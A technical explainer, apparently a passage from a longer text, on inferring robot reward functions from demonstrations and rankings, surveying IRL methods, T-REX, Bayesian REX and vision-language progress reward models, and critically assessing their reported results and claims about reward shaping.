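Later hybrid methods use the demonstrations without resetting the robot. *Accelerating Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Expert Bootstrapping* (2024) adds demonstrated transitions to the robot's replay buffer, so the program learns the value of good states before the robot reaches them. It also uses the demonstrator's next action when estimating the value of a demonstrated state, because the partly trained policy might choose a worse one. Both changes sped up learning on simulated locomotion tasks.

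*The Virtues of Pessimism in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* adds a pessimistic Q-function, which gives untested actions a low value before the robot tries them. An ordinary learner explores states away from the demonstrations even when their reward is low, because it has to visit them to discover that they score badly. On a real arm, pessimism should reduce this needless exploration, but it provides no new evidence about whether the untested actions are bad.

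### Inferring a reward from recordings alone

IQ-Learn also has an offline version, which estimates the starting-state term from the demonstrations. The objective then simplifies to

average of log π(a | s) − (1/4α) × average of r(s, a)²,

with both averages over the demonstrations. The first term is behavioural cloning, and the second is the penalty on the implied reward. The dynamics enter only through the recorded next states. Garg and colleagues reached expert performance on Acrobot, a simulated two-link pendulum, from one demonstration, but an arm in contact with a rack can reach many more states that the recordings omit.

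In those states, the network has to extrapolate. Suppose the recordings barely cover slipped plates, and the network wrongly assigns Q = 1 to the untested action of letting go. The value of a slipped plate then rises from −2 to log(e⁻² + e¹) = 1.05, and the inferred reward for lowering the plate fast, an action that does appear in the recordings, falls from 1 to −0.37.

Many offline methods therefore fit a dynamics model to a wider set of recordings. Methods such as CLARE and offline ML-IRL use this model to estimate where other actions lead, while limiting reliance on regions with little data. They avoid trial runs during inference but are not model-free. Similarly, Bajgar and colleagues recommend adding transitions from other policies, because their method learns its uncertainty about the reward only where it has data. The added actions can be good or bad, since the inverse relation holds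 for any action.

*Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents LFIRL, a method that uses neither a dynamics model nor the reward-policy loop. LFIRL runs each of its three stages once.

1. Train a diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise, on the demonstrations. Its output indicates how log π changes as the action changes, and that slope equals the slope of Q up to a known scale and a correction for a reference policy. Fit Q to these slopes, then estimate V.
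2. Choose the missing level for each state by keeping the implied rewards small along recorded transitions and setting the value of final states to zero.
3. Fit an explicit reward network to Q(s, a) − γV(s′).

The method also needs trajectories from a reference policy, which may choose commands at random. On a real arm, someone would have to collect these trajectories before inference begins, and the robot could still make risky movements during collection.

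The table gives Pearson correlations between the learned and true rewards on the same state-action pairs in simulated tests. A correlation of 1 is a perfect linear match.

| Method | Trial runs during inference | Average over six tasks | Kitchen task with a robot arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFIRL | No | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| AIRL | Yes | 0.66 | 0.44 |
| ValueDICE | No | 0.64 | 0.53 |
| CLARE | No | 0.54 | 0.24 |
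| IQ-Learn | Yes | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| Offline ML-IRL | No | 0.47 | 0.45 |

LFIRL's developers ran all the comparisons. Harmless shaping also lowers the correlation, so a low figure does not prove that a reward produces bad behaviour. Still, IQ-Learn's 0.53 suggests that its earlier 0.99 on Hopper is a poor guide to other tasks, and the two methods with learned dynamics models did not recover better rewards than the rest.

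Most evidence from real robots concerns a narrower use of rewards, in which a finished reward model labels recordings and an offline algorithm learns a policy from the labels. *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling* (2026) used 150 demonstrations of three tabletop tasks on a Franka arm. Its model, DiTaR, and three others labelled the same recordings, and the same algorithm trained a policy on each set of labels. Over ten trials per task, DiTaR's policies succeeded in 25 of 30 trials (83.3 per cent), against 13 (43.3 per cent) for the next best model. The reward labels clearly mattered, but the comparison included no policy trained by behavioural cloning, so it doesn't establish that learning from the labels works better than copying the demonstrations.

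Demonstrations also contain few failures for a reward to identify. *Dream2Reward* (2026) therefore added 50 runs of an existing policy to the demonstrations for each of four contact-rich tasks. These runs could include stalls, drops and wrong contacts as well as useful partial movements. The final policy was trained offline, but collecting the runs still required the robot to act.

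## Learning from ranked demonstrations

Recordings of failures become more useful when someone ranks the recordings by quality. Suppose a person ranks the gentle plate motion above the fast one, and the fast one above idling. A program can then fit a reward function to those comparisons by ordinary supervised learning. This step needs no dynamics model or trial runs, because the recordings being compared already exist.

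### From comparisons to a likelihood

The usual formula is the Bradley-Terry model. For two recordings A and B with returns R(A) and R(B),

P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))].

The gentle motion has a return of 6 and the fast one a return of 2, so the model assigns a probability of 403.43/(403.43 + 7.39) = 0.982 to the gentle motion being preferred. This denominator has only two terms, unlike Z in the maximum entropy model, so it doesn't need to be estimated and doesn't depend on motions outside the comparison.

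The likelihood of a ranking is the product of the probabilities of its pairs. The model ranks the gentle motion above the fast one with probability 0.982, the fast motion above idling with probability 0.9991, and the gentle motion above idling with probability 0.99998, so the whole ranking has a likelihood of 0.981. Each pair moves the weights in the direction of the difference in feature counts, multiplied by the probability the model assigns to the wrong order. For the gentle and fast motions, that multiplier is only 0.018, so the pair barely changes the weights.

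Rankings also rule out rewards that good demonstrations alone allow. Recordings of the gentle motion could not rule out a reward of zero for placing the plate. If the penalties are correctly set at 3 per contact and 0.5 per second, the fast motion scores higher than idling only when the placement reward exceeds 3. With a placement reward of 3.2, a robot could still score higher by giving up after one second. If someone records a robot giving up this way and ranks the recording last, the placement reward must exceed 7.5.

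In *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations*, Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) estimate that each random comparison halves the set of wrong rewards, so seven would remove 99 per cent of them. Real comparisons are less informative. Twelve ranked recordings give 66 pairs, but the 11 pairs of neighbours in the ranking already determine the order of the other 55. Ranking complete recordings from the same starting state also leaves the ambiguity from potential shaping.

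### T-REX

*Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (Brown, Goo and colleagues, 2019) used this likelihood to train a neural network that scores individual states. The method, T-REX, does not need the demonstrator's actions.

1. Rank a set of recordings from worst to best.
2. Cut snippets of equal length from two recordings (50 time steps for simulated robots), and label the one from the better recording as better. A dozen recordings can supply thousands of such pairs.
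3. Train the network so that its summed scores predict the labels.
4. Freeze the network and train a policy on its scores by reinforcement learning.

Some labels in step 2 are wrong because a good recording can contain a poor stretch. In most of their Atari test games, Brown and colleagues also made the better snippet start no earlier than the worse one, which favours rewards that rise as the game advances. Only step 4 needs trial runs, and the program performs that step once.

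A policy trained on the learned reward can behave better than any of the recordings. Suppose three recordings each show the plate being placed in eight seconds, with four, three and two hard contacts, and a person ranks them in that order from worst to best. Maximum entropy IRL would match their average of three contacts. A reward that fits the ranking penalises hard contacts, so training on it favours a policy that makes none.

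That step is an extrapolation, and it can go wrong. Suppose the arm held the plate with 5, 10 and 15 newtons of force, and the person preferred the firmer grips because the plate slipped less. A reward that keeps rising with force would fit this ranking, but it would also score a grip that cracks the plate above all three.

In simulation, policies trained on T-REX's reward often travelled farther than the best demonstration. For the half-cheetah, the best demonstration travelled 12.5 units and the T-REX policy 46.9. Training on the true reward gave 199.1, so much of the possible improvement was still missing. For Hopper, the three figures were 3.7, 15.1 and 15.9. The ant's policy travelled only 7.3 with better demonstrations, the best of which travelled 54.6. All three robots also received a hand-written penalty on joint torques, similar to the fixed effort penalty suggested earlier for state-only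 rewards.

T-REX beat the best of 12 demonstrations in seven of eight Atari games. In the eighth, Hero, the best demonstration scored 13,235 and T-REX scored 0. The Atari results somewhat overstate how well T-REX would do in practice, because Brown and colleagues trained three policies per game and reported the one with the best true score, which an engineer without the true reward could not do. They also used the true scores to rank the demonstrations.

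### Making the ranking by adding noise

Ranking recordings is tedious, and the available recordings may all be of similar quality. Brown, Goo and Niekum's D-REX creates a ranking automatically. It clones the demonstrator's policy, then runs the clone while replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. It ranks runs with less noise above runs with more, and passes the ranking to T-REX.

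The method assumes that performance falls steadily as noise increases. Brown and colleagues support this with a simple calculation. If the clone picks the best action 80 per cent of the time and there are many possible actions, 20 per cent of its actions are wrong without noise, 60 per cent when half are random, and nearly all when every action is random. In their tests, average performance fell almost steadily.

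The calculation only counts wrong actions, though, and some do more harm than others. A stuck clone may even do better with a little noise. Brown and colleagues found this in most of their Atari games, where a clone without noise often failed to take the action that continued play. On an arm, a small random movement might free a plate caught on the rack. Noise can also ruin every run equally. If any random command during a 100-step task makes the arm drop the plate, 5 per cent noise leaves only a 0.6 per cent chance of success, and rankings among the noisier runs then reveal little about the task. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) also warns that the assumption may fail in more complex domains.

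D-REX needs trial runs before it can infer anything. Brown and colleagues used 100 noisy runs per task. For ten-second plate motions, that would take only about 17 minutes, but the robot would spend some of that time following largely random commands near a rack. Those runs would be safer in a simulator.

Policies trained with D-REX outperformed the best demonstration in eight of nine simulated tasks. However, beating the best demonstration does not always require a learned reward. Brown and colleagues also trained policies on a constant reward of 1 per time step, and these beat the best demonstration in three of the seven Atari games. In Breakout, where the player breaks bricks with a ball, the best demonstration scored 59, the constant reward 68.9 and D-REX 94.7. The evidence for D-REX is stronger in Enduro, a racing game in which the constant reward scored 0 and D-REX 247.9.

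### Why Bayesian IRL is slow

T-REX and D-REX return one reward, although many may fit the ranking about equally well. *Bayesian IRL*, which Ramachandran and Amir introduced in 2007, instead estimates how probable each reward is given the recordings. This *posterior* probability is proportional to the probability assigned to the reward before the recordings are considered (the prior) times the likelihood of the recordings under that reward.

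Programs usually sample from the posterior using Markov chain Monte Carlo (MCMC). The program starts with some set of weights and proposes a small random change. It accepts the change if the posterior rises. If the posterior falls, it accepts the change with a probability equal to the ratio of the new value to the old one, and otherwise keeps the old weights. After many steps, the weights it has visited form a sample from the posterior.

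For the plate ranking, suppose the program proposes lowering the contact penalty from 3 to 1.5. The fast motion's return rises from 2 to 5, and the likelihood of the ranking falls from 0.981 to 0.731. If the prior gives both penalties equal probability, the program accepts the change with probability 0.75. It therefore often visits the lower penalty, which is appropriate with only three comparisons.

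Classical Bayesian IRL does not use rankings. Its likelihood is the Boltzmann model of the demonstrator's actions, which needs the optimal Q-values for every proposed reward, so each proposal requires solving a new reinforcement learning problem. Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Deep Bayesian Reward Learning from Preferences*, point out that MCMC steps run in sequence, so taking many of them is impractical when each one is slow. For an Atari game, a single sample would take more than ten hours on a powerful graphics card. At ten hours each, 100,000 samples would take 114 years.

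### Bayesian REX

In *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences*, Brown, Coleman and colleagues (2020) replaced the Boltzmann likelihood with the Bradley-Terry likelihood. Their method, Bayesian REX, has four stages.

A neural network learns to represent each state, here a stack of four video frames, as 64 numerical features. It trains on T-REX's ranking loss and on four self-supervised tasks, whose answers are already in the recordings: inferring the action between two states, predicting what follows an action, estimating the time between two states, and reconstructing the frames.

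**Freeze the network.** The reward becomes a weighted sum of the 64 features, and only those weights remain to be inferred.

**Store the feature counts.** The program adds up the features along each recording once and keeps the totals.

**The program runs MCMC on the weights.** For each proposal, it multiplies the stored totals by the proposed weights to get the returns, then computes the likelihood of the ranking. It also rescales the weights to a fixed length, because otherwise scaling up the weights of a reward that fits the ranking would always raise the likelihood.

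Much of the saving comes from the stored totals. With 12 recordings of 1,000 frames each, if every layer of the network could change, each proposal would require 12,000 passes through it, or 1.2 billion for 100,000 samples. With frozen features, the program makes the 12,000 passes only once, and then computes the returns for each proposal with 768 multiplications. Brown and colleagues drew 100,000 samples in about five minutes on a laptop.

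The five minutes do not include training the features beforehand or training a policy afterwards, which still takes a full run of reinforcement learning. The two methods also sample from different posteriors, since one learns from actions and the other from rankings. The comparison therefore shows how much faster the new likelihood is to compute, but not that the new method reaches the same answer in less time.

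One of the self-supervised tasks trains a small dynamics model, which predicts what follows an action. MCMC never uses this model, so the inference is model-free, but the full method still needs recorded actions to train it. The self-supervised tasks were not enough on their own, as policies scored at most 180 in the shooting game Beam Rider and 0 in Enduro without the ranking loss. Bayesian REX therefore uses the rankings twice, to learn the features and to infer their weights, which may make the posterior too narrow.

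### Scores in games and small grids

Brown and colleagues trained policies on the average of the sampled rewards, using the same 12 demonstrations as in the T-REX experiments.

| Game | Best demonstration | T-REX | Bayesian REX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beam Rider | 1,332 | 3,335.7 | 5,504.7 |
| Breakout | 32 | 221.3 | 390.7 |
| Enduro | 84 | 586.8 | 487.7 |
| Seaquest | 600 | 747.3 | 734.7 |
| Space Invaders | 600 | 1,032.5 | 1,118.8 |

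T-REX and Bayesian REX both beat the best demonstration in all five games. Bayesian REX scored higher than T-REX in three of them, but the Bayesian inference may not be the reason. Bayesian REX also used different features and trained the policy on raw rewards, whereas T-REX first squeezed them into the range from 0 to 1. Averaging over reward functions did matter in Enduro, where a policy trained on the single most probable one scored only 135.0.

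Brown and colleagues also compared Bayesian REX with classical Bayesian IRL in 100 small grid worlds, where finding the best policy takes little computation. They measured how far each method's policy fell short of the best possible return. With 30 optimal, unranked demonstrations, the shortfall was 0.006 for Bayesian IRL and 0.034 for Bayesian REX, which had to rank the demonstrations above random runs. Bayesian IRL was clearly better with more than five such demonstrations and only slightly better with five or fewer. Bayesian IRL can compare each demonstrated action with every alternative, which provides much more information than a ranking above random behaviour.

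The result reversed when the recordings were 20 random runs ranked by their true return. Bayesian REX fell short by 0.006, while Bayesian IRL, which treated the same runs as attempts at good behaviour, fell short by 3.078. Bayesian IRL is therefore the better choice for an engineer with expert recordings and a fast, accurate simulator of a small task, while ranking is more useful to someone with recordings of mixed quality and no such simulator.

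The samples can also help bound how badly a policy might perform, and in some games they exposed a policy that did nothing but stay alive.

### Evidence from robots

The experiments with T-REX, D-REX and Bayesian REX used games, grids and simulated walking robots, so they provide little evidence about how these methods would work on an arm in contact with a rack. *SLOT-V* (2022) adapted T-REX as a comparison method for robot arm motions meant to make the arm's goal clear to an onlooker, and ranked the motions by a clarity score. It did not use T-REX with reinforcement learning, so it does not test whether an arm can safely practise using a reward learned from rankings. Robometer, a general-purpose reward model for robots, also learns from comparisons between recordings.

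### How ranking errors show

The most common symptom is that the learned reward ranks longer recordings higher. In many games, better players survive longer, so a reward for each time step fits the ranking well. Brown and colleagues recorded a person playing Space Invaders in several ways. Hiding behind a barrier without shooting lasted 938 steps and scored 0, while shooting only some columns of aliens lasted 728 steps and scored 315. Bayesian REX predicted a return of 83.0 for hiding and 56.2 for shooting. When they compared only the first 600 steps of each recording, the predicted return was higher for shooting (34.6) than for hiding (32.4).

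T-REX compares snippets of equal length, which prevents it from learning directly that longer recordings are better. But adding the same number to every state's reward then changes both snippets' returns equally, so the training data cannot determine that number. In the Atari tests, squeezing the rewards into the range from 0 to 1 made them all positive, which leads to survival bias. As a result, some D-REX policies sat at the start screen collecting small rewards. To correct this, Brown, Goo and Niekum added recordings of doing nothing at the bottom of the ranking.

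A reward can also rely on a feature that just happens to occur in highly ranked motions. A reward of +1 per second, with no other terms, gives the eight-second gentle motion a probability of 0.982 of ranking above the four-second fast one, the same as the true reward does. Ranking the ten-second idle motion last rules this reward out. Camera images contain many more accidental features, such as the lighting on the day the operator made the best recordings. It helps to include slow, clumsy motions and quick, careful ones, so that the slower motion is not always the better one.

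Random mistakes in the ranking are less serious. When Brown and colleagues randomly swapped neighbouring recordings in the Hopper ranking, T-REX tolerated errors in up to about 15 per cent of pairs. They also paid online workers to compare videos of the eight Atari games. The workers' majority choices were right in 59 to 88 per cent of pairs, depending on the game, and T-REX still beat the best demonstration in five games. Accuracy was lowest in Enduro, where the score fell from 586.8 to 0.03.

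Mistakes that all the raters share are harder to detect, because more votes make the wrong ranking look more certain. If a video shows speed but not contact force, raters may all prefer the fast plate motion, and the program will learn too small a penalty for hard contacts. Raters judging the plate motions should therefore see the force readings beside the video.

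## Scaling to camera images and many tasks

The methods above learn one reward per task, from recordings of that task. Since 2025, several groups have instead trained a single reward model on recordings from many robots and used it on tasks that were not in its training data. The model takes a video and an instruction, such as "put the plate in the rack", and outputs a score for how far the task has progressed. Most of these models are vision-language models (networks trained on images and text) that were trained further on robot recordings. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) call them *progress reward models* in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*.

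### Labels from the clock

The easiest training labels to produce come from elapsed time. In *Large Reward Models*, Wu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) took recordings from 24 datasets, 20 of them from real robots. They picked 11 evenly spaced frames from each recording and labelled them 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1. In an eight-second recording of the gentle plate motion, the frame at four seconds gets 0.5. They then trained a network to predict the label from the frame and the instruction, without a dynamics model or trial runs.

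Training a progress model is still reward inference, because it turns demonstrations into a rule that scores new behaviour. But IRL looks for a reward under which the demonstrator's choices score higher than the alternatives, while a progress model is trained without comparing them with alternatives. Instead of modelling how the demonstrator chooses, the method assumes that every recording ends in success and that the demonstrator advances steadily. Guided cost learning used a similar assumption as a mild penalty, whereas here it supplies all the labels.

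The network learns something closer to a value function than to a reward. If the true reward is 1 on completion and 0 before, a state k steps before completion has value γᵏ, which rises during the recording just as the label does. The network therefore estimates how far away a goal is when that goal is already given. It cannot learn how much the demonstrator dislikes hard contacts, because the labels for a recording of the fast motion also run from 0 to 1, even though the plate hits the rack twice.

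The engineer then has to decide how to reward the robot for progress. If the reward at each step is the score itself, the robot can earn 90 points by hovering just short of the slot, at a score of 0.9, for 100 steps. Rewarding only the change in score avoids this, because hovering then earns nothing.

Training on time labels helped modestly in Wu and colleagues' offline tests. The average error against those labels fell from 0.378 for the original Qwen3-VL model to 0.302, and exact matches rose from 13.1 to 13.9 per cent. If the test frames are spread evenly over the 11 labels, answering 0.5 every time would give a smaller average error, 0.273. But a constant answer can't rank frames, and part of the model's error comes from the labels, since people pause and hurry. A second version of the model, which judges which of two frames is closer to the goal, had a rank correlation of 0.296 with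 the recorded order. If there are no ties, it put about 65 per cent of pairs in the right order, compared with 63 per cent before the extra training. Wu and colleagues still report that the progress score improved on imitation-learned policies in simulation and on four real tasks, so a weak score can be useful.

### Why successful recordings are not enough

A model trained only on successes tends to score failures too high. Its training data contains no frames that look like the end of the task but have low labels, so a plate that has just fallen beside the rack may score 0.9 because it resembles the frames shortly before a successful placement. If the model receives video, it can also predict the labels well by counting frames.

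A high correlation between a reward model's score and elapsed time on successful runs is poor evidence that the model can recognise failure. In *Beyond Pixels*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer on the tracked motion of objects in five successful demonstrations per task. On new successful runs, its score had a rank correlation of 0.99 with elapsed time. When the runs also included partial successes and random motions, its ranking of them had a correlation of only 0.60 with the ranking by the simulator's reward.

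*ReWiND* (Zhang, Luo and colleagues, 2025) made artificial failures by playing parts of successful videos backwards. For the plate, one could play the first six seconds of the gentle motion, then play the last two of those seconds in reverse. The plate approaches the slot and retreats, while the label rises to 0.75 and falls back to 0.5. The model can no longer predict the label by counting frames, so it has to use the plate's position.

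The model also labels a small set of demonstrations with rewards, and the robot learns an initial policy from them offline. Given a new instruction, the robot then practises briefly using the model's rewards. Zhang, Luo and colleagues report results up to 2.4 times better than the baselines on measures of reward quality and twice as good in simulated training. On a real two-armed robot, practice improved pretrained policies fivefold. However, a rewound video contains only scenes that the demonstrator passed through, so it can show a plate moving away from the rack but not a broken plate or a robot that picked up a cup by mistake.

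### Relabelled instructions and clipped episodes

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) kept the videos and changed the instructions. A video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot is a success if the instruction was to do that, a partial success if it was to put the pepper on the shelf, and a failure if it was to clean the pot. They had GPT-5 mini describe each video and plan instructions for which the video would score from 1 to 4. A smaller language model wrote the instructions, and GPT-5 mini then rejected inconsistent sets. They also made partial successes by cutting videos short while keeping the original instruction.

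The model gives each episode one score, from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Most of the 45,072 training examples come from Open X-Embodiment, a collection of about a million robot demonstrations. Another 7,337 come from RoboArena, where people scored real successes and failures of robot policies. Lee and colleagues used these data to train two versions of Qwen3-VL, with four and eight billion parameters. They then measured what each kind of data contributed to the smaller model. Error is the average distance from the correct score, so an error of 1 means the scores are off by one level on average.

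| Training data for the smaller model | Error on the whole benchmark | Error on RoboArena |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original Qwen3-VL | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| RoboArena and successful demonstrations | 1.450 | 0.797 |
| The same, plus relabelled instructions | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| The same, plus clipped episodes | 0.845 | 0.806 |

When trained only on RoboArena and successful demonstrations, the model did worse on the full benchmark than with no training. Adding the artificial failures fixed this but did not improve results on RoboArena, which contains real robot failures. Much of the rest of the benchmark consists of failures made by the same relabelling and clipping, so the fall from 1.450 to 0.845 partly measures how well the model recognises that procedure. Engineers should still record real examples of the failures they expect, such as dropped plates.

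### The comparison of 22 models

The benchmark, RoboRewardBench, has 2,831 examples from 23 datasets. None of its original task descriptions occur in the training data, and a person checked every example. Lee and colleagues tested 22 vision-language models on the same videos and averaged the errors, weighting each dataset equally. Six of the results show the range of errors.

| Model | Rank | Overall error | Error on RoboArena |
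|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 1 | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2 | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5 | 3 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| RoboReward, 4 billion parameters | 4 | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 11 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 22 | 1.607 | 1.443 |

There is some reason to doubt GPT-5 mini's second place, because it helped write and filter the artificial examples, and the people who checked the test labels saw its explanations while deciding. On RoboArena, where human evaluators assigned the original scores, it did slightly worse than the untrained eight-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL (0.847). RoboReward's lead over the general models is more convincing there, although it had trained on other RoboArena recordings.

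Errors also differ widely between datasets, which can't be seen from the averages. The model ranked first overall had an error of 0.100 on one set of pick-and-place tasks but 1.394 on two-armed towel handling. On the Stanford HYDRA data, which include sorting dishes onto a rack, it came eighth with an error of 0.890, compared with 0.495 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Someone choosing a model for a dish-rack robot from the overall ranking alone would have chosen the wrong one.

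Lee and colleagues first tested in simulation whether more accurate reward models train better policies. Across three tasks and several versions of one reward model, higher accuracy correlated with better policies (correlation 0.83). Learned progress scores trained policies nearly as well as the true success signal, while a learned yes-or-no success score did much worse.

They then trained a real WidowX arm on two tasks that were not in the reward models' training data. Training started from an existing policy and ran for 6,000 steps, with a single reward at the end of each episode. The table gives success rates over 20 trials.

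| Source of the reward | Move a toy monkey onto a towel | Open a drawer |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | 5% | 10% |
| Person | 75% | 90% |
| RoboReward, 8 billion parameters | 50% | 80% |
| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 10% | 45% |

On the drawer task, RoboReward and the human judge differ by two trials out of 20, too few to separate them. The two models differ much more clearly on the monkey task. Gemini Robotics-ER made some errors a person would catch at once. It gave a 5 to a run in which the drawer stayed shut, a 2 to a run that opened it, and a 5 to a run in which the monkey still hung above the towel. When Lee and colleagues asked it to describe the first of these runs, it reported that the gripper had closed on the handle and pulled, so it seems to have assumed the usual sequence of events from a partial view.

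### Comparisons, steps and predicted movements

Other groups have changed what the model predicts. *Robometer* (2026) combines progress scores for single frames with comparisons between whole recordings. The comparisons let the model learn from failed attempts without anyone having to assign a progress score to an event such as a dropped plate. Such comparisons are usually fitted with the Bradley-Terry likelihood.

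Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Robo-Dopamine*, trained a model on 35 million samples from real robots, simulations and videos of people. The model scores the change between two moments and can combine several camera views, which helps when the arm hides the plate from one camera. Zhang and colleagues warn in their survey that errors can accumulate when a program adds up many local estimates. If the model overestimates each of 20 steps by 0.02, a plate that never moved ends with a score of 0.4.

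*Dream2Reward* uses only successful recordings but avoids progress labels. From four recent frames and the instruction, a network predicts how a compressed version of the image would change over the next half second if the task were going well. The program compares the actual change with this prediction in two ways. The angular term a is the cosine of the angle between the two changes, which is 1 for the same direction and −1 for the opposite one. The size term m is the smaller change divided by the larger. The reward is

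a × m − 0.3 × (1 − m), limited to the range from −1 to 1.

A plate moving in the predicted direction at the predicted rate scores 1, and one moving the opposite way at that rate scores −1. A nearly stuck plate, with a tenth of the predicted change in the right direction, scores 0.1 − 0.27 = −0.17. A stall near the slot can therefore score low, even though a progress score would still be high.

The method rewards the robot for changing the scene as demonstrators usually do, much as λ log π(a | s) rewards it for choosing the actions they usually choose, so the reward contains little independent information about why they did it. It also gives the same score, 0.35, to half the predicted change and to twice the predicted change. If the compressed image changes in proportion to speed, a robot that slows down because someone's hand is near the rack can lose as much reward as one that rushes.

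Dream2Reward compares its model with the other two on real recordings, then uses all three to label data for offline policy training.

| Test | Robo-Dopamine | Robometer | Dream2Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that a success outscores a failure | 0.41 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Steps with below-neutral reward in low-rated episodes | 6.1% | 41.3% | 74.5% |
| Success of the trained policy on a real arm | 22.5% | 28% | 34.5% |

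The first row is based on 400 recordings of four tasks. Of the 234 successes, 200 were human demonstrations, while all 166 failures came from a robot policy, so a model could score well just by recognizing whether a human or a policy was controlling the robot. The second row avoids this problem because it uses rated policy runs from RoboArena.

The last row covers 200 trials per method, 50 for each of the four tasks. The policy without a learned reward succeeded in 17 per cent of trials. Dream2Reward's labels clearly improved on this, although the policies trained with rewards also learned from 50 extra robot runs per task. Dream2Reward's lead of 13 trials over Robometer could plausibly be due to chance. With the best labels, the robot still failed in about two thirds of trials.

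### Long tasks and stages

Time labels become less reliable as tasks grow longer. Suppose two recordings each last eight seconds, and one person grasps the plate after six seconds while the other grasps it after two. The same scene, with the plate just grasped, is then labelled 0.75 in one recording and 0.25 in the other. *SARM* (2025) addresses this by dividing a task into stages and estimating progress within them, so that "plate grasped" can have the same score in both recordings. It also criticises models that process every frame from the start of a run for needing more data and computation as tasks lengthen.

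Dividing tasks into stages brings back some of the work that general models were meant to remove. According to *SARM2* (2026), stage-aware models are accurate but need annotations for each task, while general vision-language models are too coarse for long tasks. The paper's model first sorts each moment into one of 22 classes of basic action that many tasks share, then uses the class to estimate progress.

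### FLORA: a short program from five demonstrations

Xu and colleagues' method, FLORA, learns a short, human-readable program from five successful demonstrations of one task, instead of relying on more recordings.

1. Someone marks the gripper, the object and the target in one image, which takes about a minute, or a detector finds them. Pretrained vision models find the same things in later videos and track points on them in three dimensions.
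2. The program expresses the tracked motion relative to the objects, so that moving the camera or the rack changes the input as little as possible.
3. GPT-4.1 divides the task into stages and writes candidate programs that turn the motion into a progress score.
4. A numerical search tunes the thresholds and weights in each candidate on three of the demonstrations.
5. GPT-4.1 sees how the best candidates did on all five demonstrations and revises them.

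The search favours programs whose score identifies the right stage, rises with time and rarely falls. FLORA therefore assumes steady progress, as the large models do. It generalises better than an ordinary network trained on five videos because a short rule about distances and angles can encode few details specific to those videos. For the plate, such a rule might give 0.3 for a grasp and then raise the score as the plate's edge approaches the slot.

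In eight simulated tasks, the ranking of successes, partial successes and random runs correlated at 0.80 with the simulator's ranking. ReWiND, the best earlier method in this test, reached 0.53. The correlations fell to 0.67 and 0.41 with the camera turned by 30 degrees, and to 0.53 and 0.45 with objects of a different colour and size.

On a real Franka arm, both methods learned to insert a peg and open a box, succeeding in all 20 trials, FLORA after 20 minutes of practice and ReWiND after 40. Only FLORA learned to unscrew a light bulb within an hour, succeeding in 9 of 20 trials. The methods differed most clearly when Xu and colleagues reused the finished reward for new versions of the box task, with 30 minutes of practice on each.

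| Change to the box task | FLORA | ReWiND |
|---|---|---|
| Box shifted by 5 × 5 cm | 20/20 | 10/20 |
| Box shifted by 10 × 10 cm | 19/20 | 0/20 |
| Camera turned by nearly 45 degrees | 15/20 | 2/20 |
| First new box | 18/20 | 0/20 |
| Second new box | 17/20 | 0/20 |

This is good evidence that one reward can serve several cameras and objects. It is weaker evidence of how FLORA compares with current reward models, because Xu and colleagues did not test RoboReward, Robometer or Robo-Dopamine. The five demonstrations must also be varied. On a simulated lever task with a shifted position, the ranking correlation fell from 0.92 to 0.17 when the demonstrations covered only an eighth of the usual range, and to 0.13 when all five were noisy.

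### Does shaping rule out reward hacking?

FLORA uses its progress score as a potential φ rather than as the reward itself. It adds γφ(s′) − φ(s) to a success signal, which is 1 if the robot completes the task and 0 otherwise. Since potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged, Xu and colleagues claim that their formulation eliminates reward hacking by construction. Tan and colleagues likewise say their shaping speeds up learning without misaligning the objective.

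The theorem guarantees that adding the progress score doesn't change which policy is best under the success signal, but not that the success signal is correct. On a real arm, something has to detect success, and Xu and colleagues' baseline without progress rewards uses a classifier. If the classifier accepts a plate leaning against the rack, the best policy may be to lean it there, with or without shaping.

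An accurate success signal can also omit something that matters, such as how gently the robot handles the plate. Suppose the robot acts ten times a second, γ is 0.99 and success is worth 1. A fast motion that bangs the plate twice takes 40 steps and is worth about 0.67. A gentle one takes 80 steps and is worth about 0.45. The best policy under the success signal is therefore to bang the plate, and shaping doesn't change which policy is best.

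FLORA also adds a milestone term. With ordinary shaping, a robot that lifts the plate and drops it ends with almost the same total reward as one that never touched it, and Xu and colleagues found that this made training unstable. They therefore record m, the highest milestone reached so far, and add γΨ(m′) − Ψ(m), where Ψ(m) is the sum of the bonuses up to m. Because m depends on the past as well as the present scene, Ψ isn't a potential over the original states, so the usual theorem does not cover this term directly.

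Their proof makes m part of the state. φ(s) + Ψ(m) is then an ordinary potential over the larger state, so the shaping theorem applies. Neither the success signal nor the robot's movements depend on m, so the best achievable value in a given scene is the same for every m. A policy that is best in the enlarged problem is therefore best in the original one.

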